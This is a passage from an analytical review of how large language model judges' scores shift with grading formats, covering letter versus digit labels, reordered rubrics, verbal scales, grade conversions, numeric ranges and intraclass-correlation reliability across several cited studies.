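| Qwen3-32B | 25.1 / 28.9 | 24.3 / 28.4 | 28.4 / 51.9 | 29.1 / 30.9 |
| Mistral Small | 25.4 / 21.8 | 25.5 / 23.2 | 26.9 / 21.6 | 23.8 / 16.6 |
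| Qwen3-8B | 30.5 / 33.0 | 28.4 / 34.4 | 36.9 / 40.3 | 28.4 / 30.9 |

On BiGGen Bench, switching to letters changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores and 31% of Qwen3-8B's. GPT-4o's MAD was 0.21, so its changed scores moved by an average of 0.21 / 0.18, or about 1.17 levels. At least 83% of them must therefore have moved by exactly one level.

### How many flips could be noise

Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to make the scoring deterministic, but they don't report how often the scores change when the same prompt is repeated, so some of the flips may be noise.

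Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, reran one GPT-3.5 model at temperature 0 and got the same answers. But when Kim and colleagues ran judges twice at temperature 0, between 2% and 36% of each judge's scores changed. Those were different judges, and some used longer scales, so the range is only a rough guide for the letter flip rates, all but one of which fall within it.

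We would expect any variant of a prompt to change at least about as many of a judge's scores as repeating the prompt would, so the judge's lowest flip rate on a benchmark in the table is a rough ceiling on its noise there. For Qwen3-32B on MT-Bench that ceiling is 28.4%, so at least 23 percentage points of its 51.9% flip rate with Roman numerals are probably a real effect. Flip rates with letters never exceed the ceiling by more than about 7 points, and usually by much less. Most of the flips with letters could be noise, but the data are equally compatible with a real effect of the same size.

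A repeat baseline alone wouldn't show that the labels themselves affect scores. The judges write feedback before they score, so any edit to the prompt could change a score by changing the feedback. An experiment would also need a harmless edit for comparison, such as rewording a sentence of the instructions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey from June 2026, lists the effect of labels among the features that systematically distort scores, but this experiment can't establish that for letter grades.

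### Agreement with human scores

A changed score may be better or worse than the original. The table shows the Spearman correlations with human scores.

| Judge | BiGGen, digits | BiGGen, letters | FLASK, digits | FLASK, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.567 | 0.563 | 0.553 | 0.556 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.534 | 0.541 | 0.519 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.542 | 0.535 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| Mistral Small | 0.507 | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.489 |
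| Qwen3-8B | 0.509 | 0.484 | 0.504 | 0.487 |

Letters raised the correlation in five of the ten cases and lowered it in the other five. The largest change was a fall of 0.025, for Qwen3-8B on BiGGen Bench. A correlation of about 0.5 on 2,780 answers has a standard error of roughly 0.014. The error is smaller when comparing two sets of scores for the same answers, but the smallest differences in the table still mean little.

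With letters, DeepSeek-V3's correlation rose on all four benchmarks and Qwen3-8B's fell on all four. On MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench, the correlation is with scores from GPT-4.1, not from people. If each rise or fall were a coin toss, a given judge would move the same way on all four benchmarks one time in eight, and at least two of five judges would do so about 12% of the time. The pattern is suggestive, but chance could have produced it.

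Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional labels, noting that GPT-4o mostly agreed better with the reference scores when it used Roman numerals. But Roman numerals lowered the correlation with human scores for DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models on both benchmarks. Testing the labels on the judge one plans to use makes sense, but these results don't justify replacing digits in general.

Li and colleagues report that the overall distribution of scores hardly changed for any judge except Qwen3-8B. Whatever the labels, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half the answers a 5, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small most often gave a 4, or the equivalent label. Upward and downward changes to individual scores must have largely cancelled out, as in the example with five answers. The MAD also limits how much a judge's severity can have changed, because the average score can't move further than the individual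 scores do on average. GPT-4o's average on BiGGen Bench can have moved by at most 0.21 points, about 5% of the range from 1 to 5.

### Reordered rubrics and reference answers

Li and colleagues tested two other changes on the same judges. They listed the levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and they added a model answer labelled as worth 5 points. The table gives the average flip rate of the five judges.

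| Change to the prompt | BiGGen Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 23.8% | 22.9% |
| Roman numerals | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| Levels in random order | 28.5% | 31.5% |
| Reference answer worth 5 | 38.8% | 44.9% |

Comparing the variants is safer than relying on flip rates alone, since a judge's noise should be about the same for every variant. Replacing digits with letters changed fewer scores than reversing the list did in all 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. The order of the list therefore seems to matter more than the labels, perhaps because judges favour certain positions in it.

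Including the reference answer changed the most scores and gave some of the best agreement with human scores. A prompt with more useful information should change some scores, so a high flip rate isn't necessarily bad. When the reference answer was labelled as worth 1 to 4 points instead of 5, several judges tended to give other answers that same score, and agreement with human scores was worse.

### What else changes with a letter grade

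Switching a judge from digits to school grades can change the symbol, the number of steps and the symbol's associations. The Ant Group experiment isolates the symbol fairly well. It always used five levels and gave the judge a description of what an A meant, which left less room for associations from school reports. If those associations had mattered much, one might expect letters to change more scores than Roman numerals, which schools rarely use as grades. Letters changed more scores in 10 of the 20 combinations.

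A full school scale has many more steps. The university in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) uses thirteen letter grades, from A+ to E. Tests that give judges a scale like this and change nothing else are hard to find, but experiments with numbers suggest that a judge wouldn't use all thirteen grades equally often.

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges grade the same 15,406 answers as accept or reject, from 1 to 5, and from 0 to 100. They calculated the effective number of levels as

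$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers that get score $k$. The sum is the chance that two randomly chosen answers get the same score, so a judge that uses five scores equally has a $D_2$ of 5. The judges' values were 1.7 to 2.0 for accept or reject, 3.3 to 4.2 for the five-point scale, and 7.0 to 9.9 for the scale from 0 to 100. The longest scale has about twenty times as many values as the five-point one, but it gave only two to three times the effective number of levels.

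A label's associations can affect scores even when the number of steps stays the same. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, ten models rated how toxic sentences were on seven-step scales, either from 1 to 7 or from −3 to 3. With the scale from −3 to 3, the models overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to the 1 to 7 scale. A harmless sentence should get a −3, but the models probably associate 0 with neutral text. The effect shrank when a longer prompt explained what each score meant.

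People make a similar mistake. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) describes a 1991 survey experiment in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. The respondents took a negative number to mean the opposite of a quality instead of its absence.

Jo and colleagues tested five language models on scales with 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, with or without negative numbers and decimals, changing one feature at a time. On average, each change moved a score by about a tenth of the scale and put about 20% of texts in a different third of the scale. Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive, particularly to negative numbers. Some of this may be random variation, because the models ran with their default or recommended sampling settings.

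A rubric did not make the scores in that study more stable, which seems to conflict with the finding that longer prompts reduced the problem with the −3 to 3 scale. But Jo and colleagues' rubric split toxicity into several aspects for the model to score separately, while the longer prompts in the other study described what each number meant, which is more directly useful to a model that misreads a 0.

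Letters can also influence a model when they aren't grades. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested models that return a choice or a score without writing any text. One of them, Cloudflare's Clef Flash, chose the better of two texts labelled A and B. When the labels and the order were swapped separately, the order made almost no difference. But the label A raised a text's probability of winning by 8.6 percentage points when the model compared jokes and other short humorous texts, while the label B raised it by 8.2 points for summaries. Because the preference reversed with the task, it can't come simply from reading A as a good grade.

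### Words in place of numbers

Many judges use words as grades. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reprints an earlier pair of prompts in which one judge rates answers from "Very Bad" to "Very Good" and the other gives a number up to 10. The reprinted prompts differ in both the labels and the number of steps, so comparing the results wouldn't show which difference affected the scores.

Agrawal and Mamidi replaced their models' usual verbal scales, which had four or five levels, with scales of three or seven. This shifted the average scores but often didn't change the ranking of the texts. When they repeated the scoring with the same scale, scores moved by an average of at most 1.4 points out of 100. But the descriptions changed along with the number of levels, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

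An older study comes closer to isolating the effect of words. In 2023 Kocmi and Federmann, at Microsoft, introduced GEMBA, a method for grading translations with GPT models. They prompted the models for a score from 0 to 100, one to five stars, or one of five phrases, from "No meaning preserved" to "Perfect translation". The stars came with nearly the same five descriptions as the phrases. They converted the phrases to 0 to 4, averaged the scores for each translation system, and counted how often the averages ranked two systems in the same order as professional human ratings.

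| Format | GPT-4, with reference translation | GPT-4, without | GPT-3.5-turbo, with | GPT-3.5-turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 89.8% | 87.6% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Stars | 91.2% | 89.1% | 89.4% | 84.3% |
| Phrases | 89.1% | 91.2% | 82.5% | 62.0% |

The format made little difference to GPT-4, and neither stars nor phrases were consistently better. The weaker GPT-3.5-turbo did worse with phrases, especially when it had no reference translation. On single translations, though, GPT-4 with a reference agreed less with the human ratings when it used phrases, with a Kendall's tau of 0.22 to 0.27, depending on the language pair, compared with 0.33 to 0.38 for stars. Both formats had five levels, so the number of levels can't explain this gap.

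Star ratings were harder to extract automatically. For two stars, the models might write "2", "two", "two stars" or two star symbols, and they sometimes answered in the language of the translation. Kocmi and Federmann had to write separate rules for these replies.

A judge that grades in words can still give nearly everything the same grade. In *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers* (2023), a model rated most of the students' exam answers "good" or "very good".

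### Turning letters into numbers

Averaging letter or word grades requires a rule for converting them to numbers. The order of the grades doesn't determine that rule. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) explains that there are infinitely many possible ways to assign numbers to ordered labels.

Suppose a judge gives ten answers four As, four Bs and two Cs. If A to E stand for 5 to 1, the average is 4.2, which normalises to 80 out of 100. If A, B and C stand for 95, 85 and 75 percent, the average is 87. The grades are the same in both cases, but the results differ by 7 points, which a researcher could easily mistake for a difference in leniency.

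The next table adds two conversions that universities use. The grade points come from *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*. The last column comes from *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, in which Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026) used their university's conversion policy to grade language models on coursework from McGill University.

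| Grade | Equal steps | Percent | Grade points | McGill course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 95 | 4.0 | 8.45 |
| B | 4 | 85 | 3.0 | 6.95 |
| C | 3 | 75 | 2.0 | 5.45 |
| D | 2 | not needed | 1.0 | 4.95 |
| Lowest grade (E or F) | 1 | not needed | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of the ten answers | 4.2 | 87 | 3.2 | 7.25 |

Grade points give the same normalised result as equal steps, because 3.2 out of 4 is 80%. The McGill values are spaced much less evenly. An A is worth 1.5 points more than a B, a C only 0.5 more than a D, and a D 4.95 more than an F.

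In that study, people and an automatic grader, with no LLM judge involved, sorted the models' answers into four levels from Mastery to Beginning, plus a category for work they couldn't grade. Zhang and colleagues treated these as A, B, C, D and F. In their worked example, a model reaches Mastery on 80% of problems and the next two levels on 10% each:

$$0.8 \times 8.45 + 0.1 \times 6.95 + 0.1 \times 5.45 = 8.0$$

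An average of 8.0 falls in the range for an A−.

The large penalty for an F affects the order of real models. When the models repaired programs with syntax errors, OpenAI's o3-mini reached Mastery 82.4% of the time, more than any other model. But 9.6% of its answers were ungradable. Its average by the conversion table is 7.44, below the 7.87 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached Mastery only 78.4% of the time but had no ungradable answers. If an F were worth 4.45, half a point less than a D, the two models would tie at 7.87. (Zhang and colleagues list o3-mini's grade as an A−, although 7.44 falls in their range for a B+.)

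Readers can check whether the conversion could decide such a comparison by calculating, for each grade, the share of each model's answers that got that grade or better. If one model's share is at least as high as the other's at every grade, no conversion that respects the order of the grades can give it the lower average. Here o3-mini has the larger share of Mastery grades, but Claude has the larger share of gradable answers, so which model comes out ahead depends on the conversion. To make this check, readers need the number of answers with each grade, not just the average.

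Percentages create a similar problem at the bottom of the scale. *Relative impacts of different grade-scales on student success in introductory physics* (2019) describes the American system, in which an F covers 65 different whole-number percentages, a D covers 5, and each of the higher letters covers 10. An average can change a lot depending on whether an F is converted to 60% or to 0%, even though both are failing marks.

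Some grading rules use a range of numbers for each verbal grade. Examiners in the Thai bar exam first decide whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is, and then choose a score from the range for that combination. For correct answers, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, give these ranges:

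| Reasoning | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 |
| Some | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 |
| Good | 7–8 |
| Very good | 9–10 |

A 5 could mean "some" or "acceptable", so readers can't always tell the verbal grade from the score. The choice of word can also change the score a lot. Three examiners read an answer that reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive section of the law. One considered the reasoning unusable and gave the answer a 1, while the other two considered it good and gave the answer a 7 and an 8.

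Claude Haiku 4.5, one of 26 LLM judges in the same study, gave a score of either 3.5 or 7.5 to each of the fifteen answers that the three examiners had also marked. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe this as a collapse into pass and fail. The conversion may also explain it, because 3.5 and 7.5 are the midpoints of the ranges for "some" and "good". A judge that picked one of those two words for each answer and took the middle of its range would produce these scores.

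Teachers also convert numbers to letters, and can adjust the boundaries between letters to correct for a judge's severity. In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked homework more strictly than a human grader. With lower boundaries, the models' marks would have given most students the same letter as the human's marks did. The comparison used each student's average over four assignments, which smooths out many errors in individual marks.

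## The same answers scored from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100

Changing the numerical range should matter even less than changing the labels. If the range affected only the units, a text that gets 4 out of 5 would also get 8 out of 10 and 80 out of 100. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, by a group at Harvard and three other American universities, tests how closely judges' scores follow this pattern.

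Six models graded 5,497 items on all three ranges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the much smaller Mistral 7B. The items came from six benchmarks: STS-B (how similar two sentences are in meaning), ToxiGen (how toxic a statement is), MoralChoice (decisions in moral dilemmas), TruthfulQA (answers to questions that invite common misconceptions), SummEval (news summaries) and MT-Bench. The judges ran at temperature 1 with reasoning switched off, and they could use fractions on every range. A judge could express the same verdict as 3.7, 7.4 or 74, so the experiment varies the size of the numbers but not how finely a judge can grade.

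Twelve graduate students, six women and six men, scored 150 of the items, 25 from each benchmark, on all three ranges. They used each range in a separate session, about a week or more apart, and saw the items in a new random order each time. This made earlier scores harder to remember.

### Intraclass correlation

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which begins by splitting each score into four parts:

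$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives item $i$, and $\mu$ is the average of all the scores. The term $\alpha_i$ is how far the item lies above or below that average, $\beta_j$ is the rater's leniency, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_\alpha}{\sigma^2_\alpha + \sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}$$

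Differences in leniency, $\sigma^2_\beta$, appear in the denominator, so they lower the ICC. Pearson's correlation ignores them.

With $n$ items and $k$ raters, the researchers estimate the ICC from three "mean squares", which measure the variation between items ($M_{\text{items}}$), between raters ($M_{\text{raters}}$) and in the remainder ($M_{\text{rest}}$):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{M_{\text{items}} - M_{\text{rest}}}{M_{\text{items}} + \frac{k}{n}\,(M_{\text{raters}} - M_{\text{rest}}) + (k-1)\,M_{\text{rest}}}$$

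In the earlier invented example, judge A gave the five texts 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and judge B gave them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so their scores had a Pearson correlation of 1.

- The texts' average scores are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, which have a variance of 2.5. Multiplying by the two judges gives $M_{\text{items}} = 5$.
- The judges' averages are 7 and 5, which have a variance of 2. Multiplying by the five texts gives $M_{\text{raters}} = 10$.
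- The quality of the texts and the leniency of the judges explain every score exactly, so $M_{\text{rest}} = 0$.

The ICC is therefore 5 / (5 + 0.4 × 10), or 0.56. If B were two points more generous, it would be 1.

The ICC also rises when the texts differ more in quality, even if the judges disagree by the same amount. Suppose A gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and B gives 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The judges are still two points apart on every text, but $M_{\text{items}}$ is now 20 and the ICC rises to 0.83.

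A second version, ICC(A,k), measures the reliability of the average of all $k$ raters' scores. When the single-rater version is between 0 and 1, ICC(A,k) is higher, because averaging cancels part of the raters' differences. For the first pair of judges above, ICC(A,k) is 0.71.

### Each judge compared with itself

To measure how consistently each judge scored the same answers across the three ranges, the researchers converted its scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and treated each range as a separate rater. An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 would mean that the range made no difference. The table shows three of the six judges.

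| Benchmark | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| ToxiGen | 0.967 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| STS-B | 0.955 | 0.922 | 0.939 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.921 |
| SummEval | 0.875 | 0.678 | 0.597 |
| MT-Bench | 0.868 | 0.680 | 0.479 |

Across all six judges, the average was 0.958 on MoralChoice and 0.949 on ToxiGen but 0.740 on MT-Bench. Stronger models also varied on open-ended answers, though less than Mistral did. GPT-4o reached 0.822 on MT-Bench, and Gemini reached 0.895 on SummEval.

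Some of this inconsistency would have appeared without any change of range. At temperature 1, a judge's scores vary from run to run, and the study didn't score the answers twice on the same range to measure that variation. *Rating Roulette* (2025), which also used SummEval and MT-Bench, found low agreement between runs with an identical prompt. If random variation were the only cause, every pair of ranges should agree about equally well, and on MT-Bench they nearly do. The average ICC was 0.726 between 0–5 and 0–10, 0.752 between 0–5 and 0–100, and 0.743 between 0–10 and 0–100. The differences in Mistral's agreement on SummEval look more like an effect of the range, since its ICC was 0.684 between 0–10 and 0–100 but 0.543 between 0–5 and 0–100.

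A judge that gives most answers similar scores will have a low intraclass correlation (ICC), even if its random errors are small. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges score 5,000 responses ten times each. The scores changed with the random seed and clustered near the top of the scale, so they varied little between responses and contained a good deal of noise.

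An earlier study, *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* by Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), measured both kinds of consistency in GPT-3.5 and four open models with about 7 billion parameters. The models rated texts for harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, with 1,000 texts for each quality. They scored from 1 to 5, from 1 to 10, with five phrases from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and with yes or no. The study drew five scores per text to see how well each model reproduced its own results, then compared the formats with one another.

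For these older models, switching between numbers and words changed the scores more than doubling the range did. Scores from 1 to 5 agreed better with scores from 1 to 10 than with ratings chosen from five phrases, which also give five levels. Yes-or-no answers agreed poorly with scores from 1 to 10 on every criterion.

An earlier version of Mistral 7B was the most consistent model, even though GPT-3.5 did far better as a chatbot on MT-Bench. But a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. In the 2026 study, Mistral was one of the steadiest judges on ToxiGen, yet it had the lowest overall agreement with people on two of the three scoring ranges.

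Lee and colleagues compared the ranges using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when ratings match perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. They used Pearson's correlation only to compare their judges with GPT-4. *Grading Scale Impact* wrongly criticises their study for comparing ranges with Pearson's correlation, which would miss a judge grading more harshly on one range than on another.

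### Judges compared with people

For each item, the researchers compared the average score of the twelve people with that of the six judges. The judges always used the same range as the people.

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
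| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10, both overall and on four of the six benchmarks. On the other two benchmarks, agreement was highest on 0–100 for STS-B and on 0–10 for MT-Bench.

Overall, the average gap between people's and judges' scores was also smallest on 0–5, at 11.1% of the range, compared with 12.2% on 0–10 and 11.5% on 0–100. By this measure, though, 0–5 was best on only three benchmarks. On 0–5, MT-Bench had the smallest gap of any benchmark, at 8.5%, but also the lowest ICC. This can happen when most answers get similar scores, because the gaps stay small even if the judge ranks the answers in the wrong order.

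The range made less difference than the choice of judge:

| Judge | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.744 | 0.728 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.731 | 0.684 | 0.714 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.696 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.596 | 0.592 | 0.643 |

On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o's ICC was 0.220 higher than Mistral's. Changing the scale changed each judge's ICC by at most 0.072, the difference for DeepSeek. On every scale, the average of all six judges' scores agreed with people better than GPT-4o's scores alone.

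The largest disagreements between people and the judges were usually about a single detail, whichever range was used. In one news story, Bayern Munich's manager tore his trousers during a win over Porto, and the summary said Porto's manager had a hole in his trousers too. On the 0–5 scale, people gave this summary an average of 1.69 and the judges gave it 4.10, a mistake that a different range would not fix.

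### When pooling hides disagreement

Across all 150 items, the panel of six model judges looks extremely reliable on the 0–5 scale, with an ICC of 0.944, close to the 0.957 for the twelve people. The results for the separate benchmarks are quite different. The first two columns below come from the paper and appear to give the ICC for the average of each whole panel, which favors the people because there are more of them. The last two columns remove that advantage by converting each panel's ICC, $R$, to that of a single rater with the formula $R/(k-(k-1)R)$, where $k$ is the number of raters on the panel.

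| Benchmark | 12 people | 6 judges | One person | One judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| ToxiGen | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| MoralChoice | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| MT-Bench | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| SummEval | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

On the first four benchmarks, individual judges agree with one another more than individual people do. On MT-Bench and SummEval they agree much less, so the results of evaluating summaries with a single judge would depend heavily on the choice of judge. The other two ranges show the same pattern.

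The pooled figure doesn't show this because the ICC rises with the variance between items, and mixing benchmarks greatly increases that variance. Suppose two judges score four summaries for quality. One gives 4, 5, 4 and 5, and the other gives 5, 4, 5 and 4. They also score four harmless sentences for toxicity, and one gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 while the other gives 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their correlation is −1 within each set, but the ICC for all eight items is 0.90 because both judges give high numbers to summaries and low numbers to harmless sentences.

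The researchers call this a "reliability illusion" and attribute it to benchmarks such as STS-B, where the right score is fairly clear and judges can follow it closely. Differences between the benchmarks' average scores, as in the example, may also contribute. Pooled agreement between judges and people can mislead in the same way. The pooled ICC was 0.853, but the ICC for grading a chatbot's answers was 0.517.

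### How far the advantage of 0 to 5 generalises

Twenty-five items per benchmark are too few to find the best range for each one. A correlation of 0.5 on 25 items has a standard error of about 0.15, which is larger than the difference between the best and worst ranges on MT-Bench. Using the same items on every range reduces the error in a comparison, but the paper gives no confidence intervals, so MT-Bench may be an exception by chance. The overall result is based on more data, and 0–5 beat 0–10 on five of the six benchmarks. If neither range were better, a range chosen in advance would win on at least five benchmarks about 11% of the time.

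People and judges changed ranges together, so the lower agreement on 0–10 could come from either. Some evidence suggests it came from the people. The judges' panel was slightly more reliable on 0–10 than on the other ranges, while the people's panel was least reliable there. The change was concentrated among the six men, whose reliability fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while the women's barely moved, from 0.933 to 0.932. The men's agreement with the judges fell by 0.088 and the women's by 0.026. Six people per group are too few to show much about men and women in general, but the difference suggests that a few raters account for much of the result. Comparing the judges' scores on every range with one fixed set of human scores would separate the two explanations.

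The researchers checked whether random sampling could explain the ranking of the three ranges by running Llama and Gemini at four temperatures. The 0–5 range had the highest agreement with people, or tied for it, in six of the eight comparisons. But Gemini's agreement on the 0–100 range was 0.704 at temperature 0.7 and 0.784 at temperature 1, a larger difference than between any two ranges at temperature 1. The ranking is therefore less secure than the paper's conclusion that agreement is "largely insensitive to temperature" implies.

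The published prompts for STS-B and ToxiGen have placeholders for the lowest and highest scores. Those for MT-Bench, SummEval and TruthfulQA contain a fixed range of 0 to 5, and the one for MoralChoice contains 0 to 100. The researchers presumably replaced these numbers for each range, but the paper doesn't show the other versions. The MT-Bench prompt also divides 0–5 into bands from "Poor" to "Excellent", so any change to those bands would have changed the rubric as well as the range.

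Even if the advantage is real, it applies to scores with fractions. Many judges must give whole numbers, which leaves six possible scores on a 0–5 scale and 101 on a 0–100 scale. A judge limited to six scores can't separate texts as finely, however well it agrees with people. The human raters were all graduate students, whose standards may differ from those of teachers or ordinary users. The judges couldn't reason before scoring, though most leading models now can. The study also covers only three familiar ranges that start at 0, so it doesn't show how scores would change with an unusual range or one that starts at another number.

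A 0–5 range seems a reasonable first choice, but it is worth testing on the material being graded. The results don't justify converting existing 0–10 scores to 0–5, because dividing every score by two changes only the units.

### Texts with more than one defensible score

Comparing a judge's scores with an average human score assumes that each text has one right score. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines texts for which a single rater would accept more than one score. This can happen when the instructions are vague or the text lacks context. For example, a remark can be toxic if the speaker was serious and harmless if the speaker was joking. This differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater is sure of one answer but raters choose different ones.

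Most evaluations force raters to choose one option, which loses information. Suppose 20% of raters consider a comment toxic, 50% consider it harmless, and 30% find both answers reasonable. If the last group splits evenly, 35% of raters will answer "toxic". A second comment that 35% consider toxic and 65% consider harmless gets the same result, though half the raters would accept "toxic" for the first comment and only 35% for the second. A website that wants to remove anything people could reasonably call toxic needs to know this difference. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't reveal it, however many raters there are, unless the instructions say how to answer when both options seem reasonable. One way to capture it would be to add a "Maybe" option for comments that fit both answers.

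When more than one answer is reasonable, people and models may choose differently, and this can change which judge looks best. On a toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh when raters had to choose a single answer. When raters could mark every answer they found reasonable, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

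This method covers fixed sets of options, not continuous ranges, so it can't directly explain the results for 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. On a continuous range, a rater undecided between a 3 and a 4 can give a 3.5, but fractions don't help when a text deserves a 0 on one reading and a 5 on another, because a 2.5 would be wrong on both. In one ToxiGen statement, a friend with a landscaping company says all his employees are white. On the 0–5 scale, the twelve people gave the statement an average toxicity of 1.88 and the judges gave it 0. The average could mean that most people found it mildly toxic, or that some found it very toxic and others not at all. A lower ICC would count against the judges in both cases, even though a 0 might be defensible in the second.

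### Judges that answer only 0 or 100

*Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) describes a competition in which teams built judges to score answers about a given text from 0 to 100. The organisers noticed that models given only this range often answered just 0 or 100. Some also switched to a scale from 0 to 1.

The published averages fit this description for one of the two teams' judges, Mistral 7B. It gave ordinary answers an average of 62.5, with a standard deviation of 47.9. For scores between 0 and 100 with that average, the largest possible standard deviation is

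$$100\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375} \approx 48.4$$

and a judge reaches it only by giving nothing but 0 and 100. Mistral came very close. The other judge, Gemma 3 27B, had a standard deviation of 27.5 where the maximum was 37.6, so it must have used more of the scale. Part of Mistral's result may be an artifact, because the organisers multiplied every score of 1 or less by 100 to rescue answers on the wrong scale. A real 1 out of 100 would have become full marks.

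Mistral gave extreme scores, but it didn't clearly separate bad answers from good ones. When Šindelář and Bojar shuffled the words of an answer or paired it with the wrong source text, Mistral's average score fell only from 62 to 55, while Gemma's fell from 83 to 33.

The organisers had their own judge, GPT-4.1-nano, score from 0 to 5 and multiplied the results by 20. Its average fell from 66 to 13 in the same test. They recommend choosing the range carefully, but describe this as a preliminary observation and ran no experiment to test it. Their judge was a different model, and its prompt described every score in words, from "completely wrong" for 0 to "completely correct" for 5. Those descriptions may have helped more than the shorter range. In *Grading Scale Impact*, where both ranges allowed fractions, a Mistral 7B model agreed with people better on 0–100 than on 0–5. Giving one judge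 both ranges, with the same six descriptions at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on the longer one, would show whether the range or the descriptions made the difference.

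## Thirteen numerical ranges on the same answers

The three ranges that the Harvard group compared all start at zero and end on a round number. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim and colleagues also tested unusual ranges, such as 0.74 to 1.48. In their main experiment, GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six benchmarks and then graded its own answers on thirteen ranges.

The prompts differed only in the lowest and highest possible scores. The judge could give fractional scores and had no rubric. The questions came from MATH-500 and AIME (competition maths), GPQA (expert-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), Arena-Hard (demanding requests to a chatbot) and IFEval (requests with explicit constraints, such as a minimum length).

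### Averages and single answers

Kim and colleagues normalised all the scores to a scale from 0 to 100 and took the 0–5 range as the reference. Their disagreement rate is the share of answers whose normalised score on another range, $t$, differs from the reference by more than 10 points:

$$\text{DR}_{10}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|S_{i,t} - S_{i,\text{ref}}| > 10\,\big]$$

Suppose an answer gets 4 out of 5, which is 80 on a 100-point scale. A score of 9 out of 10 is 90, exactly 10 points higher, so it doesn't count as a disagreement, but a score of 95 out of 100 does because it is 15 points higher. The last column below pools the counts for all six benchmarks.

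| Range | Arena-Hard average | IFEval average | MATH-500 average | Disagreement with 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 86.5 | reference |
| 0 to 1 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 85.7 | 15.6% |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 86.8 | 9.6% |
| 0 to 50 | 94.8 | 82.5 | 87.2 | 10.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 10.7% |
| 0 to 1000 | 93.9 | 80.8 | 87.4 | 10.2% |
| 3 to 15 | 94.3 | 81.4 | 85.8 | 15.7% |
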